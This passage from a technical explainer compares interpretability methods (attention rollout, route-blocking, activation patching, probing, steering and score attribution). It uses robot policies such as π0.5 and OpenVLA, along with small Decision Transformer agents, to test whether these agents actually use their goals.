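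Attention sinks make the problem worse. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that attention rollout in six language models concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and that the results for different sentences were hard to tell apart.

### What the multiplied weights leave out

For the small network, it is possible to write down exactly what the goal adds to the action token if the attention weights stay fixed and there are no feed-forward parts or normalisation. Let $g$ be the goal token's input vector, and let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the matrices with which the heads in layers one and two turn a token's vector into what they add to another token. The goal's total contribution is then

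$$0.01\; g M_2 \;+\; 0.46\; g M_1 M_2.$$

The two numbers come from the attention weights, but what the goal adds also depends on the vectors $gM_2$ and $gM_1M_2$, which rollout leaves out. If $M_1$ discards the part of $g$ that specifies the goal, the indirect route carries nothing useful despite its 0.46. If $gM_2$ is 46 times as long as $gM_1M_2$ and points the opposite way, the two contributions cancel.

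Attention weights and their products are never negative, so every additional path from the goal to the action raises the goal's rollout score, even if that path undoes the effect of another. Value vectors do interfere with one another in practice. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that value vectors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B point in all directions relative to a layer's output, so they can add to it or cancel one another. The lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measure are never negative either, so they don't distinguish between these two cases.

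*LIG* (2026) points out that rollout also ignores the feed-forward parts. These omissions can change the conclusion, as *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) shows with DINOv2-L, an image transformer with 24 layers. The rows of its rollout matrix are nearly identical, which would mean that every image patch ends up with almost the same mixture of the inputs. Yet the network's patch vectors differ enough to be used for labelling individual pixels and estimating their depth. In an agent with such a rollout matrix, the goal would have nearly the same score for a background patch as for the token that produces the movement. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention alone would spread information, not of what happens to the network's activations.

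Rollout also takes the attention weights as given, although the goal may have determined them. If the instruction makes the action token attend to the red cup rather than the blue one, the cup's position reaches the action token from the image, and rollout attributes that contribution to the image. To detect the instruction's effect on attention, one has to change the instruction and recompute the weights.

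### Cutting the routes in two robot policies

Blocking a route shows whether the robot can do its task without it, which multiplying attention weights cannot show. *VLA-Trace* blocked routes in π0.5 and OpenVLA, running 200 episodes for each blocked route on each of the four LIBERO suites. The table gives success rates in percent. For π0.5, the "image–text exchange" is attention in both directions between image tokens and text tokens.

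| Policy and cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no cut | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Action cannot attend to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| No image–text exchange | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Both of these cuts | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| Action cannot attend to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, no cut | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Action cannot attend to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
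| Action cannot attend to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 needs the image–text exchange but not the direct route from the instruction words to the action tokens. Without the exchange, the action tokens could still attend to the instruction words, but this did not help the model choose among the ten goals.

The attention mask explains much of the difference between OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA's image tokens come before its prompt, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to the instruction. Only later prompt tokens and the action tokens can attend to it. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the text therefore closes every route from the instruction to the action. In π0.5, the same block leaves the route through the image tokens open.

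The zeros for OpenVLA still overstate the importance of its instruction. The cut removes the whole prompt, including fixed words such as "What action should the robot take to". The prompt tokens also carry information about the scene, because they come after the image and can attend to it. This is probably why OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0 percent of Spatial episodes when its action tokens could not attend to the image. In *VLA-Trace*, blocking only the newline made almost no difference, while blocking everything in the prompt except the newline again gave zero success. Blocking only the instruction words would have tested goal use better.

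The effects of blocking attention also don't match the amounts of attention blocked. In π0.5, *VLA-Trace* found that the action tokens placed roughly 19 percent of their attention on the wrist camera's image and 9 percent on the main camera's. Blocking attention to both images reduced average success from 96.9 to 1.0 percent. The beginning-of-sequence marker gets at least as much attention as both images together, yet blocking all the text, including the marker, lowered success by at most 1.5 points on every suite except LIBERO-10.

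### When a second cut repairs the damage of the first

On LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, π0.5 failed in all 200 episodes when the image–text exchange was blocked. When the action tokens were also blocked from attending to the text, it succeeded in 71.5 percent of episodes. Attending to the text must have made the policy worse in the first case, since the second block only removes information and a lack of information therefore cannot explain the earlier failure.

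One possible reason is that the action tokens never encountered text tokens without image information during training, because text tokens normally attend to the image. But such text tokens helped on LIBERO-Object, where also closing the direct route lowered success from 71.5 to 46.0 percent, so the harm must depend on the task. Most LIBERO-10 instructions have two parts, such as turning on a stove and then putting a pot on it. Without image information, the text tokens may not represent which part comes next, and the arm may keep attempting the wrong one. Counting how often the robot completed the first part would test this.

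π0.5 can do most of these tasks without any instruction, but a researcher who had tried only the first cut could easily have concluded that it must combine the instruction with the image to do them. Together, the two cuts block every route from the text to the action, except that the instruction's length slightly affects the positions of later tokens.

The result with both cuts is thus an estimate of how much each suite's scenes reveal about the task. The next table compares it with two other estimates: π0.5's success with an empty instruction, which Grant and colleagues measured, and the success of the policy that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone.

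| Condition | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, all instruction routes cut | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 56.6 | 5.8 | 55.0 | 31.6 |
| Policy trained on images alone | 86.0 | 9.8 | 90.2 | 99.6 |

In all three estimates, the success rate is about one in ten or lower on LIBERO-Goal and far higher on the other suites. The image-only policy comes closest to measuring what the scenes reveal, because it learned to use them without instructions. An empty prompt seems to disturb π0.5 more than cutting the routes does, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model.

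### What π0.5's image tokens carry

Knockouts show that π0.5 needs its image tokens to mix with the text, but they don't show what the image tokens take from the text. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses activation patching to find out. The researchers built scenes with two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. They ran the policy with an instruction to pick up the apple and copied in activations from a run with the same images but an instruction to pick up the banana.

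They compared three predicted paths of the robot's hand: the original path $\tau_o$, the path after patching $\tau_p$, and the path $\tau_r$ that the policy predicts when the instruction really does name the other object. Their score is

$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_p - \tau_o,\ \tau_r - \tau_o\rangle}{\lVert \tau_r - \tau_o\rVert^2}.$$

$E$ is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the other object and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. Unlike an attention weight, $E$ can be negative, which happens when a patch pushes the hand away from that object.

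In π0.5, patching only the image tokens in the middle layers redirected the hand, even though the camera images were identical in both runs. The image tokens must therefore have picked up something from the instruction. The same patch had no effect in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, two policies whose image tokens cannot attend to the instruction. In those policies, the text tokens carry the information from the instruction. In layer 18 of MolmoAct2, patching as few as four text tokens had 89 percent of the effect of patching all of them.

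The researchers also tested whether the action tokens receive the object's name or its location. They paired the apple scene with one in which the objects were swapped and the instruction named the banana, so the target was on the left in both. They then patched the input that the action-generating part of each policy receives from the rest of the network. If this input carried the object's name, the patch should have sent the hand to the banana on the right. It had almost no effect in any layer of the three models ($|E|$ was at most 0.022). Patching the noun itself in early layers did send the hand to the other object. So the early layers compute the target's location from the noun, and the action tokens mainly receive that location.

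A late-layer instruction token may therefore hold a location instead of the word at its position, and an image token may hold part of the goal. Adding up attention by token type cannot separate attention to the goal from attention to locations.

Most of the transfer also happens in a few layers. In π0.5, patching three neighbouring layers at the right depth moved the hand more than 70 percent of the way to the other object. When the researchers let the action tokens attend to the rest of the network only in layers 14 to 16, a real robot succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full policy. An average of attention over all 18 layers therefore mostly measures connections that this robot didn't need. The patching experiment covered only the first moment of an episode and 13 pairs of objects, but the robot trials covered whole tasks, including grasping and placing.

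### Two routes with opposite effects

Zhang and colleagues had found that π0.5 reached moved objects more often without its direct route. They also tested the route through the image and found that the same instruction can help through one route and do harm through the other.

Researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one in five LIBERO-Object scenes, keeping the instruction the same. To test whether π0.5 could still locate the requested object, they measured attention from the words of its name to the patches showing it in the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent. Across nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received 6.4 times the average attention for the image. They received only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named a different object, so the attention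 depended on the name and not just on how noticeable the object was. In four other policies, including π0, the object received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average when the instruction named it.

Yet π0.5's gripper first closed at the requested object's old position in 121 of 200 episodes and on the object itself in only 42. Either the policy did not use the location it had found, or something else overrode it.

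To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately. In one condition they stopped the image tokens from attending to the instruction, and in the other they stopped the action tokens from attending to it. The table gives counts out of 200 episodes. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where a different task's object had stood during training, so the robot might have been repeating a movement it had learned. The strict count excludes those cases.

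| Cut | First close on the object, strict count | First close on the object, all tasks | First close at the old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 43 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 6 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 104 | 61 | 81 |
| Both routes | 4 | 11 | 86 | 8 |

Cutting the image route eliminated all 29 reaches, which shows that π0.5 used the location in its image tokens. Cutting the direct route raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches in the unmodified policy, none without the image route and 71 without the direct route.

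Opening the image route raised the strict count from 4 to 64 when the direct route was closed, but only from 0 to 29 when the direct route was open. Something besides the instruction also draws the arm to the old place, because the gripper still closed there in 86 episodes when neither route was open. The usual task in these scenes would also send the arm there.

An attention score cannot represent this conflict, because an average of attention weights has no sign and so cannot show whether a route moves the arm toward the goal or away from it. The action tokens' attention to the instruction belongs to the direct route, which leads the arm away from the requested object in the rearranged scenes. A policy with a higher goal share might therefore follow its instruction less well. Attention rollout would add the two routes together and give the goal a higher score than either route alone, even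 though their effects partly cancel.

The action tokens' attention to the object also did not reflect the change in behaviour. Cutting the direct route left that attention almost unchanged, at 1.04 times its normal value in the median episode, while the number of reaches more than doubled. Cutting the image route reduced the attention to 0.54 times its normal value. The instruction therefore affects where the action tokens attend through the image tokens.

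Zhang and colleagues also cut the routes for the object's name alone. Stopping the image tokens from attending to the name eliminated all the reaches, but stopping the action tokens from attending to it left 30, about as many as in the unmodified policy. The direct route's influence must therefore come at least partly from other instruction tokens, which can take in the name by attending to it. Measuring only the action tokens' attention to the name would miss that influence.

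### What the direct route carries

To find out what the direct route contributes, Zhang and colleagues applied goal replacement to a single route, so that the two routes received different instructions. They used two tasks, with 50 episodes in each condition.

When both routes carried the instruction to pick up the alphabet soup, the gripper closed at the soup's old place in 29 episodes. When the action tokens instead received the instruction for another object, or no instruction, that number fell to 9, and reaches to the soup rose from 21 to 41. In the orange juice task, giving the action tokens an instruction for another object sent the gripper to the other object's old place in 16 episodes. The gripper never went there when the action tokens received the juice instruction or no instruction.

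So the direct route can carry the remembered location of the requested object. The evidence is limited because each task shows the effect clearly for only one of the two instructions. For example, the orange juice instruction did not noticeably draw the arm to where the juice had been.

The direct route can guide the gripper correctly in the original scenes because the remembered place is the right one. In these scenes, the gripper closed on the right object in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route and in 213 of 250 without the image route. Training on such scenes does little to favor one route over the other, and tests on them cannot show which route the network will follow when the two would lead to different actions.

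The architecture does not determine what a route carries either. Image tokens can attend to the instruction in both π0 and π0.5, but this route singles out the named object only in π0.5. When Zhang and colleagues closed π0's direct route, the gripper still went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never to the moved object. They also changed the object's name in the instruction and measured how much the image tokens' keys and values changed. The patches showing the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the patches showing neither in π0.5, but only about half as much in π0.

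### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues used the two cuts to build a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which needs no further training. At each step in which π0.5 refines random noise into a movement, it predicts a velocity $v$, the direction and speed of the change. PSG computes this velocity three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to attend to object names ($v_{\text{no image route}}$), and with the action tokens unable to attend to the instruction ($v_{\text{no direct route}}$). The differences measure what each route contributes:

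$$v_g = v - v_{\text{no image route}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{no direct route}}.$$

The policy then follows

$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d,$$

which removes the direct route's contribution and adds five times the image route's contribution.

Suppose the requested object is now on the right, its old place is on the left, and movement to the right is positive. The normal velocity is −0.2. Without the image route it would be −0.3, and without the direct route it would be +0.1. Then $v_g = 0.1$ and $v_d = -0.3$, and the corrected velocity is $-0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6$, so the arm now moves to the right.

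Methods that strengthen the whole instruction can have the opposite effect. They compare the normal velocity with the one predicted without any instruction and amplify the difference. If the velocity without an instruction is 0, the instruction's total effect in this example is −0.2, so amplifying it drives the arm further to the left. Zhang and colleagues found such a case with CAG, a method of this kind, which reduced the number of reaches to the moved alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most episodes with CAG, the gripper closed on the butter that stood in the soup's old place.

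The next table compares the methods on the original LIBERO tasks and on three LIBERO suites with moved objects. A reach means the gripper first closed on the requested object, or first touched it in tasks without grasping. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Original tasks, success | Moved objects, reach | Moved objects, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 62.6 | 31.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 87.7 | 61.1 | 29.6 |
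| π0.5 with PSG | 95.2 | 76.5 | 44.7 |

The gain was largest on LIBERO-Object, where reaches rose from 22.0 to 52.6 percent and successes from 16.6 to 40.8 percent. The team had chosen the weights of 5 and 1 partly by using episodes that also appear in this evaluation. On the episodes that shared no task or starting state with the ones used to choose the weights, success still doubled, from 13.9 to 28.2 percent.

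Each half of the correction helps by itself. In a separate test on 200 episodes with moved objects, the unmodified policy reached the object 42 times. Removing the direct route's contribution raised this to 75, strengthening the image route raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105. The extra computation makes each prediction take about 50 percent longer. PSG also lowered success on another benchmark with rearranged layouts, from 85.8 to 82.5 percent.

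Attention weights did help to predict where PSG would work. For five objects, Zhang and colleagues compared the attention that an object's patches got from its own name with the most they got from any other object's name. The patches for the soup, the butter, the chocolate pudding and the orange juice got more attention from their own object's name, and PSG added 21 to 36 reaches out of 50. The barbecue sauce's patches got more from another object's name, and PSG added none. Five objects are a small sample, and the weights indicated only whether an object's name picks out the right place in the image, not whether the policy uses its goal. On π0, where the name does not pick out the right place, PSG produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes.

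## What does finding the goal in the agent's activations show?

Attention weights don't show what information a token takes in. Researchers can look for that information by training a probe to recover something specific, such as the requested object, from the network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, those vectors encode the goal, but the agent may not act on it.

### Training a probe on a goal

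A probing experiment starts with situations in which only the goal varies. Jiang and colleagues took ten scenes from LIBERO-Object, each with six possible targets, and used six instructions per scene that differed only in the name of the object to put in the basket. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all 60 combinations of scene and instruction, saved the vectors at the instruction tokens, and averaged them over the tokens to get one vector per combination and layer.

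They then fitted a linear probe for each layer. If the rows of $X$ are the saved vectors and each row of $Y$ has a 1 for the requested object and a 0 for the other nine, the probe's weights $W$ and offsets $b$ minimise

$$\lVert XW + \mathbf{1}b^\top - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. For a new vector, the probe predicts the object with the highest score.

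A linear probe's accuracy is evidence that the activations encode the goal only when it is measured on held-out examples. Each vector contains far more numbers than there are combinations, so the probe could fit almost any labels on its training examples, even random ones.

Every scene also came with six different targets, so a probe that detected only the scene would identify the right target about one time in six. In ordinary robot recordings, where each scene has one usual task, the same probe would appear to decode the target perfectly.

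Researchers can also check a probe by retraining it with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang, whom Jiang and colleagues cite, introduced such control tasks in 2019. Suppose a probe is 95 percent accurate at predicting from the activations whether the target is a drink. The researcher then splits the ten objects into two random groups and trains the same probe to distinguish those. If it reaches 94 percent, it has probably just learned which name belongs to which group, and the first result is no evidence that the network represents drinks as a category. The first result is stronger evidence if the probe reaches only 55 percent on the random groups.

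This control doesn't help with the target's identity, because randomly relabeling the ten objects leaves the task equally easy. A better baseline is a probe on the instruction tokens before the first layer. It should already be almost perfect, since the instructions differ only in the object's name. The residual connections then carry that name forward, so the network needs to do little for a probe to find it at the same tokens in later layers. Jiang and colleagues report neither the control nor this baseline.

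### The right target in the activations, the wrong one in the gripper

The probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly in both policies, before and after fine-tuning on robot tasks. Yet when Jiang and colleagues asked for an object other than the scene's usual target, the robots rarely went for the requested object. The team tested two more policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot clearly approached or tried to grasp each object.

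| Setting | Policy | Requested object | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The probe could still recover the name from the instruction tokens, so π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did not fail because the name was missing from those tokens. The probe does not show whether information about the name reached other tokens.

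In another of the team's experiments, a layer-by-layer comparison of predicted movements, naming a different visible object changed the predictions more than naming an absent one did, but less than a random sentence did. This shows that the instruction affected the prediction, but not that it moved the arm closer to the new target. The measurements also come from only one successful episode per policy.

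For π0.5, the requested object may have had more influence than the table suggests. In 157 of 200 episodes of a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, the gripper closed where the requested object had stood during training. It closed at the usual target's position in only 36. LIBERO-Object uses two positions for its targets, so for some pairs of objects, the requested object's training position is where the usual target now stands. If the arm goes there, the test can't show whether it followed the new instruction or ignored it. Zhang and colleagues used pairs without this overlap, which may explain part of the disagreement. The teams may also have tested different versions of π0.5.

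Fine-tuning did change how the instruction tokens represent the target. Jiang and colleagues split the vectors from before and after fine-tuning into 12 shared components and measured how much of each component's variation the scene and the target explain. The part that only the scene explains is

$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{scene+target}} - R^2_{\text{target}}.$$

If scene and target together explain 90 percent of the variation and the target alone explains 20 percent, the scene's unique share is 70 percent. At every layer they analysed from the second onwards, all 12 components shifted towards the scene and away from the target. This is consistent with a policy that has come to rely on the scene, but a component that varies little with the target can still determine the action if later layers respond strongly to it. Jiang and colleagues don't claim a causal link.

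### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe can miss the goal if it is applied to the wrong layer or tokens. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the position of a robot's hand from the first layer, but the position of its target only later. The target's position appeared at the instruction tokens and the final token between layers 12 and 21. In the part of the model that generates movements, it appeared only from layer 18, with a larger error. A probe of layer 5 alone would have missed it. For these tests, the researchers moved the arm and the object separately. In normal episodes the arm approaches the target, so a probe could estimate the target's position from the arm's.

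The activations can also encode the goal in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Suppose a network represents "red" as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and "blue" as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a feed-forward layer can learn an equivalent computation. A more flexible probe would also find the colour, but it would fit arbitrary control labels more easily too.

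Averaging activations over tokens can also erase the goal. If "red" adds 1 to one token's activation and −1 to the next token's, and "blue" does the reverse, the average change is zero for both.

### Changing what the probe found

To learn whether the agent uses a decoded goal, researchers can alter that part of the activations and watch the action. Let $u$ be a direction of length one along which the activations differ between two goals, and $\bar x$ the average activation. Removing the direction means setting every activation to the average along $u$:

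$$x' = x - \big((x - \bar x)\cdot u\big)\,u.$$

Steering means pushing the activation along the direction by a chosen amount $c$:

$$x' = x + c\,u.$$

Suppose that after the removal, the arm no longer responds differently to requests for the red and blue cups, and that steering towards "blue" sends it to the blue cup when the request is for the red one. Together, these results would be good evidence that the goal influences the action through this direction. As with activation patching, a large push can produce activations unlike any natural ones, so several values of $c$ are worth trying.

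If neither removing nor steering the probe's direction has an effect, the agent may still use its goal through another direction. For example, the activations might have two coordinates, where the first gives the goal exactly and the second gives it with some noise. A probe will rely on the first and predict the goal perfectly. If the later layers use only the second, removing or steering the first does nothing, even though the agent uses its goal. Training a new probe after the removal would reveal the second copy.

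Redirecting the arm also doesn't show whether the altered activations represent the name of an object or a place to reach for. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching activations between three kinds of paired runs. Comparison A is the test with the swapped apple and banana, in which the target is in the same place in both runs. In B only the requested object differs, and in C only the layout differs. For each comparison, the table shows whether the hand should switch to the other object if the copied activations carry a name, and whether it should if they carry a place.

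| Copied information | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the requested object | switch | switch | stay |
| Layout of the scene | switch | stay | switch |
| Location of the target | stay | switch | switch |

Early vectors at the noun behaved like the first row, early image tokens like the second, and deeper text tokens like the third. The words are identical in both runs of comparison C, yet copying these deeper text tokens redirected the hand, so they must contain location information from the image. At the layers that matter most to the action-generating part, the patches produced 42 to 88 percent of the full shift in B and C, but at most 5 percent in A.

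This suggests one way for a goal to be decodable but unused. At a late layer, the noun's token may still contain the object's name, and a probe will find it, but the action depends on a location that earlier layers have already computed. If that location is wrong, the name's presence at the late layer doesn't correct the action.

Swann and colleagues caution that patching shows where information can be transferred but doesn't show that the network holds it only there. What they call a location may also be a plan for a particular movement. They confirmed that the choice of layer matters for whole tasks. When they adapted the robot policy MolmoBot so that its action generator received input from layer 24 alone, it picked up the object in 54.7 percent of simulated trials, compared with 25.7 percent for layer 12 alone.

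### Adding up an action score

In a small enough network, researchers can break an action's score into the contribution of each part. Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained a Decision Transformer with one layer and two heads to move around a grid. Reaching a green square earns a point, and hitting a wall or a moving obstacle loses one. The network predicts each move from only the current return and state tokens. With a requested return of 0.9, the agent heads for the green square. At 0 it avoids the square, the walls and the obstacles, and at −1 it avoids only the square and the walls.

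Bloom left out the normalisation steps, so the preference for one move over another is a plain sum:

$$\text{score}_{\text{forward}} - \text{score}_{\text{right}} = \sum_c o_c \cdot (w_{\text{forward}} - w_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the state token, and the $w$ vectors turn the sum of these vectors into scores. The components are the token's initial vector, the two heads and the feed-forward part.

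The agent avoided walls mostly because of the state token's initial vector. Bloom roughly calculated that a wall directly ahead changes the preference for moving forward by −3.17, an empty square by 0.27 and the green square by 1.42. The vector's contribution doesn't depend on attention or on the requested return.

One head attended to the state token rather than the return token whenever something stood in front of the agent. The attribution suggests that this shift discourages moving forward when the return is positive, because the return token's vector favours moving forward, while what the head takes from the state token opposes it when an obstacle is ahead. Attention alone would have been misleading, because it made the head appear to ignore the goal exactly when a collision threatened.

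To check this, Bloom replaced the head's output with its average, and the agent then walked into obstacles even when asked for a return of 0.9. When Bloom did the same to the other head, an agent asked for a return of −1 entered the green square from above. Bloom describes these analyses as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The estimate of the return token's effect leaves out the head's value matrices, which transform the vector before it reaches the state token.

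### MemoryDT and its instruction

Bloom's next agent, MemoryDT, has three layers with eight attention heads each, and it receives an instruction as well as a target return. It starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and finds a key on one side and a ball on the other. It should turn towards the object that matches the first one if the target return is high, and towards the other object if the target return is 0. The first object is the instruction, and it has no token of its own because it is part of what the agent sees at the start.

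*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023) shows attention maps for one head in the first layer. With a requested return of 0.90, the state and action tokens attended to the observation that contained the instruction, not to the return tokens. With a requested return of 0, the state tokens still attended to that observation, but later return and action tokens attended to one of the return tokens. Measuring the share of attention on goal tokens only at the usual high requested return would have made the return look irrelevant to this head.

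Changing either the instruction or the return tokens changed the agent's preference between moves. In one situation, the agent was almost undecided between left and right, with a difference of −0.07 between their scores. Switching the instruction from key to ball moved the difference to −8.3, or odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of right. Switching all the return tokens between 0 and 0.90 moved it to −5.1, or about 160 to 1. Activation patching traced the instruction from the first observation directly to the state token that predicts the move. Patching the return gave confusing results, and Bloom wondered whether they contained a mistake.

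A few months later, Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, looked for the instruction inside the observation's vector. MemoryDT builds this vector by adding learned vectors for each feature at each position, such as "key here" or "green there". Bloom and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls in positions where the agent might see its instruction, and computed the direction along which they varied most. This direction separated keys from balls in all these positions. Like a successful probe, this showed that one could read the instruction from the observation's vector, but not that the agent used it.

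So they predicted that if the instruction is a key, adding two balls in other positions should push the total towards "ball" and make the agent turn the wrong way, although the key is still there. The two decoys usually had 80 to 90 percent of the effect of swapping the instruction. The decoys moved the vector less far along the direction than a real swap does, which may explain why their effect was smaller. Single decoys were less predictable. In one case, a key in one position had 43 percent of the pair's joint effect, while a key in the other had 3 percent.

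When Bloom and Bailey instead set the value along the direction by hand, the agent's preference changed much as it had with the decoys. The decoys also worked on a second model trained on the same data.

The exception was one arrangement of the two targets with a high requested return, where reversing the direction didn't reverse the turn. The instruction is just as easy to decode in that arrangement, since the direction depends only on the first observation. This may be the arrangement in which Bloom had earlier seen the agent hesitate, turn round and look at the instruction again before choosing. A decoded goal can therefore control the action in most situations but not in all.

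These analyses didn't establish how MemoryDT's heads combine the instruction with the return. Later work has applied similar methods to robot policies. In 2025, Häon and colleagues identified internal directions that steer a robot's movements. Swann and colleagues used paired runs, which separate names from locations more cleanly than MemoryDT's single direction could. The exact sums of Bloom's one-layer agent don't carry over to larger networks, because these normalise their vectors at many points and pass them through many layers.

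### What each method costs and how it goes wrong

The methods require very different amounts of computation. Jiang and colleagues ran the network 60 times for each version of a policy that they probed on LIBERO-Object. *VLA-Trace* used 9,600 simulated episodes to compare five combinations of blocked attention with an unmodified baseline in two policies. Swann and colleagues made more than 775,000 patches, but each required only a prediction at the start of an episode.

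In the table, a false positive makes an agent seem to use its goal when it doesn't, and a false negative does the opposite.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | How much do the chosen tokens attend to the goal tokens? | Attention weights | Low: ordinary runs are enough | A marker among the goal tokens draws attention whatever the goal is | The goal arrives through other tokens, or without attention |
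| Probe | Can a classifier recover the goal from these activations? | Activations | Low to moderate: labelled runs and controls | The instruction tokens still hold a name that the agent ignores | The goal is in another layer or token, or in a non-linear form |
| Goal replacement | Does the action change when the goal does? | Inputs and actions | Moderate: matched runs for each goal | The two runs differ in their random noise | Both goals call for the same action |
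| Blocking, patching or steering | Does changing this part of the network change the action? | Ability to edit the network while it runs | High: new runs for every place tested | The edit creates unnatural activations that happen to produce the behaviour | Another part of the network holds a copy of the goal |
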